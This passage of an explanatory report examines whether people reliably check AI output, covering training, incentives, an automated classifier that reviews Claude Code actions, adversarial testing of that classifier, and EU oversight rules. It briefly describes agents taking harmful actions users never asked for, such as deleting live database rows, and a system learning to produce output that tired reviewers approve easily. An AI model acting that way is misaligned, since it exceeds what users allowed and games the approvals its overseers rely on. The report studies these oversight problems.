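With so few students, the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions accepted to a rise of about 13. The analysis left out five students who spent less than 30 seconds on the lesson, although some staff would click through a training page just as quickly. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce overreliance. One of those texts took about five minutes to read and also made people less likely to reject correct advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people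 may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems in earlier research.

A much longer lesson had uneven results. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues studied 19 high-school students on a summer course in June 2025. The students spent two and a half hours learning why language models invent facts and how to verify their answers. Before and after the lesson, they answered questions about current events and looked for links to support one side of a debate. Their behaviour improved strongly on the questions but hardly changed in the search for links.

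Time may be part of the reason. The first round gave students ten minutes to answer four questions and ten minutes to find ten links, which is two and a half minutes per question but only one per link. The improvement on the questions also doesn't necessarily mean that students checked more, because Li and colleagues counted choosing a more suitable tool as good practice, as well as verifying its output. They had no comparison group, so students could have improved through practice alone.

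Before the lesson, all of Li and colleagues' students said they knew language models could be inaccurate. In Estonia, students who read the full lesson didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than those who read only the introduction. If people already know that AI makes mistakes, telling them again is unlikely to change much. In *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention*, Du (2026) surveyed 432 students and found that their willingness to verify depended on feeling able to check as well as on seeing a risk. The survey measured willingness rather than actual checking, but the result suggests that staff may benefit more from practice at finding a figure in a report than from another talk about errors.

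Instructions to check everything also have limits. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes a chemistry class in which students used AI to help write reports and were explicitly told to verify and correct the references. Many spent over an hour doing this, but 49% of the reports still contained fabricated references.

This could happen even if no student skipped the check. If each report started with ten fabricated references and its author removed 93% of them on average, about half of the reports would still contain at least one. The instructions may have prevented many errors, but the class had no group without instructions for comparison. The library suggests time pressure, overconfidence and disengagement as possible reasons for the errors that remained.

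Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that the instruction can backfire. As models improve, the errors that remain are the ones students can't catch, so they check, find nothing and conclude that the tool is reliable. Rowe reports no experiment, but the argument fits the complacency account. It applies mainly when nobody tells people what they missed. Trainers can plant errors and reveal them afterwards to show staff that a figure may be wrong even when a check finds nothing, much as the Berlin trainees learned from seeing their aid fail.

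### Paying people to be right

Money should help if people skip checks because the effort isn't worth it to them. The strongest evidence that incentives can work with a modern chatbot comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and hidden instructions determined whether it gave right or wrong answers.

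People consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people let the AI do the thinking and adopt its answer with little scrutiny.

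The third experiment tested pay and feedback together. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus for a right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the faulty advice, compared with 20% in the other group, but still followed it more often than not.

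By contrast, Beck and colleagues' small bonus made no meaningful difference to how well people checked emissions tables. The size of the bonus may be part of the reason. Twenty cents per puzzle is roughly 20 times the most an average worker could expect per table from the emissions bonus, which also depended on doing better than other people.

Feedback may matter more than money. Someone who trusts the assistant and immediately learns that its answer was wrong has a reason to check the next one more carefully. A worker who only gets a bonus at the end of a task doesn't learn which tables she got wrong. Shaw and Nave gave the same people both pay and feedback, so the whole improvement could have come from feedback. They would have needed two more groups, one with only pay and one with only feedback, to separate the two effects.

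The tasks also differed in how much effort could help. A person who distrusts their first answer to a puzzle can often solve it by thinking longer, but thinking longer won't help someone check emissions figures if they don't know the rules. Paying people should therefore help them catch altered digits more than it helps them catch breaches of the rules.

Incentives also have to reward the right behaviour. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. Someone who is paid for right answers and not penalised for wrong ones does better by guessing than by saying "I don't know". A clerk paid this way might confirm a doubtful total instead of passing it to a colleague.

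Immediate feedback is hard to give at work. Researchers know the answer to a puzzle, so they can tell people at once that they got it wrong. In an accounts department, nobody knows whether a total is right until someone checks it against the invoice. The company could give clerks feedback on a sample of totals that staff have already verified, but the clerks would still get none on most of their decisions.

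Professional penalties are another incentive, and they don't always work either. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who admitted citing an invented precedent, promised it wouldn't happen again, and cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, and says that decisions have levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter. But the database doesn't include lawyers who checked their citations and removed the false ones. If more lawyers are using AI, a steady number of decisions could mean that they are checking more carefully.

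People may also defer to a machine even when they care a lot about the outcome. Scientific American describes simulated drone missions in which people judged whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of the ones the robot disputed. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, says "these people were really trying", although they knew nobody would die.

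### What a bonus would cost under a deadline

The earlier invoice example gives a rough idea of how large a bonus would need to be. A check takes 80 cents' worth of the clerk's time but is worth only 32 cents to her, because the company bears most of the cost of an error. Each check has a 1.6% chance of catching an error, so a $30 bonus for each error she catches would add an average of 48 cents to the value of a check, just enough to cover her time. The company could afford this bonus, since each error costs it $100.

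Under the deadline, the same check costs her $2.40, so the bonus would have to be $130 for each error she finds. That is more than an error costs the company. The company would do better to give her more time or make the check quicker.

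## Whether to keep, reserve or replace the human confirmation

If paying the clerk to check a total costs more than the error would, the company could stop asking her to check it. Software could review the routine totals and show her only the ones it flags. Or the company could ask her to confirm only figures where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Some researchers prefer to keep the confirmation and make people think harder before giving it.

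### Letting software review routine items

Supporters of replacing human confirmation argue that frequent prompts give people more decisions than they can make carefully. Anthropic makes this argument about Claude Code, whose permission prompts often come in the middle of a project.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its paid individual plans and its Team plan. A program called a classifier judges whether each action is risky, lets safe actions go ahead and blocks the others. When it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on these plans would get the same default the following week.

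Anthropic's evidence includes the experiment in which testers missed most of the planted commands and a comparison of real sessions from May and June 2026. The comparison used only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with automated review.

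These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how often its safety system flags each kind of session, so they don't show which kind of review is safer overall. If the system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, about 6 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 7 in every 10,000 automated sessions would contain serious harm that it flagged, making automated review slightly worse. Automated sessions can run longer, which gives them more chances to be flagged.

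Anthropic also doesn't report assigning users to the two kinds of review at random. Automated review was optional at the time, so the people who turned it on may have been more experienced or have used Claude Code for different work. The grading could also favour automated review if the grading model and the classifier miss the same kinds of harm, because harm that gets past the classifier would then be missing from the results. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off of 7, but that doesn't answer the other objections.

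Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, reducing its miss rate from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A company that relies on software to check figures would therefore need to retest it after each update, including on errors it used to catch.

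Anthropic acknowledges that automated review doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What software can check in a figure

A figure is in some ways easier for software to check than a command. To judge a command, software has to work out what the user wanted and what the command might damage. To check an invoice total, it only has to add up the parts and compare the result. Software can also convert units, compare dates and look for a number in the source document, and it does these things just as well when a deadline is close. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) defend human oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but they also recommend automatic checks of "properties that do not require judgement".

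Choosing a definition often requires judgement. A company may report one emissions figure for all its sites and another for its European sites, or calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. Software can enforce a written rule if the report labels each figure clearly. If the label is vague or the rule is ambiguous, someone has to decide what the figure should mean.

Software can also repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. Suppose the company digitises a report and a blurred scan turns 533 into 553. The AI copies 553, and a program that searches the digitised text finds 553 and reports a match. A person looking at the scan might catch the error, as might a second program that reads the original image independently.

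The earlier example of 1,000 emissions figures had 10 altered digits, 5 values from the wrong cell and 5 breaches of the reporting rules. The next table compares three ways of checking them. The first row uses the detection rates from the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The other two rows are based on the assumptions that the software catches every altered digit and three of the values from the wrong cell, and that it flags 40 figures in all. Staff then resolve each flag correctly in 48 seconds. In the last row, an accountant also spends five minutes on the notes in each of the 50 source reports and finds four of the five rule breaches.

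| Process | Errors caught | Errors that pass | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person checks every figure | About 14 | About 6 | 13.3 hours |
| Software checks, and staff see only what it flags | 13 | 7 | 0.5 hours |
| The same, and an accountant reads each report's notes | 17 | 3 | 4.7 hours |

On these assumptions, software does almost as well as a person who checks everything, in a fraction of the time. But it mostly takes over comparing figures with their sources, which people already did fairly well, rather than spotting rule breaches, which they usually missed. A figure with the wrong definition matches its source, so the software wouldn't flag it, and staff who saw only flagged figures would never see it. The company could use some of the time saved to have someone who knows the rules look for these errors.

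### Asking only where a mistake is costly

Another answer is to reserve human confirmation for the decisions that matter most. Mitchell and colleagues treat expert attention as scarce. They propose specifying in advance what an AI agent may do without approval, so that people approve only the decisions that need human judgement. For consequential steps, they suggest the agent could offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

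The earlier cost rule can supply a threshold. A check is worth doing if the loss it would prevent is greater than

*c* ÷ (*p* × *d*),

the cost of the check divided by the chance that it finds an error. If 0.5% of totals are wrong and a check finds 80% of the errors, a check that costs $0.80 is worth doing when an error would cost more than $200. Under the deadline, when the same check costs $2.40, the threshold rises to $600. The company could set the software to ask only about invoices above the threshold, so that the clerk wouldn't have to make this judgement in a hurry.

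However, the software may fail to identify large invoices. If the AI reads a $9,000 invoice as $90, a rule based on the AI's figure will skip it. This may do little harm when the company is paying a supplier, because the supplier will ask for the rest, but a customer who is billed too little may not mention it. Comparing the invoice with the original order would be safer than relying on the AI's figure alone.

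Small errors can also add up. A mistake that adds $5 to each of 10,000 invoices costs $50,000, though no single invoice would reach the threshold. The company could protect itself by having someone check a random sample of the invoices below it. Even a small sample would probably expose an error that affects every invoice, but rarer errors need larger samples. If 1% of the totals are wrong and the checker finds 80% of the errors she looks at, a sample of 100 has only about a 55% chance of revealing one.

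The harm an error does also depends on when someone notices it. A wrong total in a draft budget is easy to correct, but a mistaken payment may be impossible to recover. The company could therefore ask for confirmation once, just before the money leaves, instead of each time the AI extracts a figure. The prompt would still have to show the amounts, which Citibank's did not.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards from monitoring it live and from steering it. An audit suits figures that the company can still correct. The Internet Society's *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*, which announces a discussion of that report, points out that approval prompts help only if users can recognise a mistake and intervene in time. Using fewer prompts gives people more time for each, but doesn't help them recognise a wrong definition.

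### Making people think before they approve

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and knowledge that people need to oversee it. They want developers and employers to protect these abilities. Asking for fewer confirmations wouldn't do that on its own. At important moments, software might ask users, "what assumption does this approval rest on?" or "what evidence would change your mind?" It might also have them record their own view before seeing the AI's. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also stop rewarding staff for how much work they approve.

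The question about assumptions suits some figures better than others. For an emissions figure, a good answer might be "that this row covers the whole company", and writing that down could prompt someone to read the footnote. For a copied invoice total, the only assumption is that the AI copied it correctly, and comparing the two numbers is quicker than writing an answer. If each answer takes 20 seconds, answering for all 1,000 figures would take more than five and a half hours, and many answers would probably be "looks right".

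Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the proposals in their position paper. In the earlier experiment with AI plans for a writing task, people weren't significantly better at catching errors with a similar question about assumptions than with a button marked "Proceed".

They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat approval as a sign that an AI system did well, and use it to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to produce output that is easy to approve. Unread approvals can mislead a company even if they aren't used for training. In the earlier example with 20 errors in 1,000 figures, a user who caught 40% of the errors would reject 8 figures. A company that counted rejections would put the system's error rate at 0.8% when it is really 2%. Because 0.8% is below the 1% break-even point for checking invoice totals, the company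 could wrongly decide that checks were a waste of money.

Planted errors would give a better estimate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known mistakes into an AI system's output to see whether users catch them, and giving users who miss them a break, different work or more training. With ten planted errors, a checker who normally catches 80% of errors would catch five or fewer about 3% of the time, compared with about 83% of the time for one who normally catches 40%. The software must then remove the planted errors so that they don't end up in the accounts.

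Other measurements are easier to misread. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get quicker while approval rates stay the same. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to it. For example, staff who know that quick approvals look bad could leave the dialog open while they answer email. Time was also a poor guide to accuracy in the emissions experiment.

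One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while keeping track of a longer plan. This reply is weaker for extracted figures, because a clerk can evaluate an invoice total, like a search result, without following a plan. She also has less skill to lose, since comparing two numbers takes little training. The argument applies more strongly to an accountant who stops preparing emissions figures and gradually forgets the rules.

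Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these can help, but say that people rarely study explanations closely and that no interface prevents fatigue after hours of approvals. Showing people the relevant row of a table means they don't have to study an explanation, but it doesn't help someone too tired to read the headings.

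### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

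Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to confirm each output. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions, for instance in law enforcement and border control. A high-risk system that required confirmation only before decisions with serious consequences could therefore comply. One that left routine review to software might also comply, if people could still monitor and overrule it.

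The EU postponed these requirements through an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the full text. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already on the market by then generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

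Much ordinary work with figures probably falls outside Article 14. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. Copying totals from suppliers' invoices doesn't obviously fit any of these. Similar software could fall under the rules if a bank used it to read applicants' incomes from payslips and assess their credit.

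A separate duty to support staff's knowledge of AI already applies and isn't limited to high-risk systems. As amended, it doesn't require an employer to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of knowledge, and it doesn't mention confirmation prompts.

### What a recorded click can prove

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems will themselves have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provision doesn't mention time, but a clerk with an hour to confirm 200 totals could reasonably argue that she lacks the necessary support.

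An organisational chart can show who was supposed to check a figure, and a log of confirmations can show who clicked and when, but neither shows that anyone compared the figure with its source. Companies may still be tempted to treat such records as proof of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

People can still use the log to decide who gets the blame. If the clerk confirms all 200 totals in her hour, her name is on every one, although, as in the earlier example, she has had time to check only 75 properly. If one of the other 125 is wrong, an investigator who looks only at that entry will find that she approved it. Looking at the whole hour would show that she couldn't have checked everything, and might lead the investigator to ask who set the deadline.

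Timestamps can therefore show only that some checks didn't happen. Even a record that she opened the invoice wouldn't prove that she checked the total. Planted errors show how well she checks in general, but not whether she checked a particular total.

By clicking "Confirm", the clerk may also mean either that she has compared the total with the invoice, or only that she has the authority to approve the payment and accepts the company's process for checking it. A dialog could record these separately, for example as "I compared this total with the invoice" and "I authorise this payment". If software had done the comparison, the log would name the software and the manager who decided to rely on it, instead of the clerk. A clerk short of time could then authorise a payment without claiming to have checked it, though she could still click the first statement without opening the invoice.
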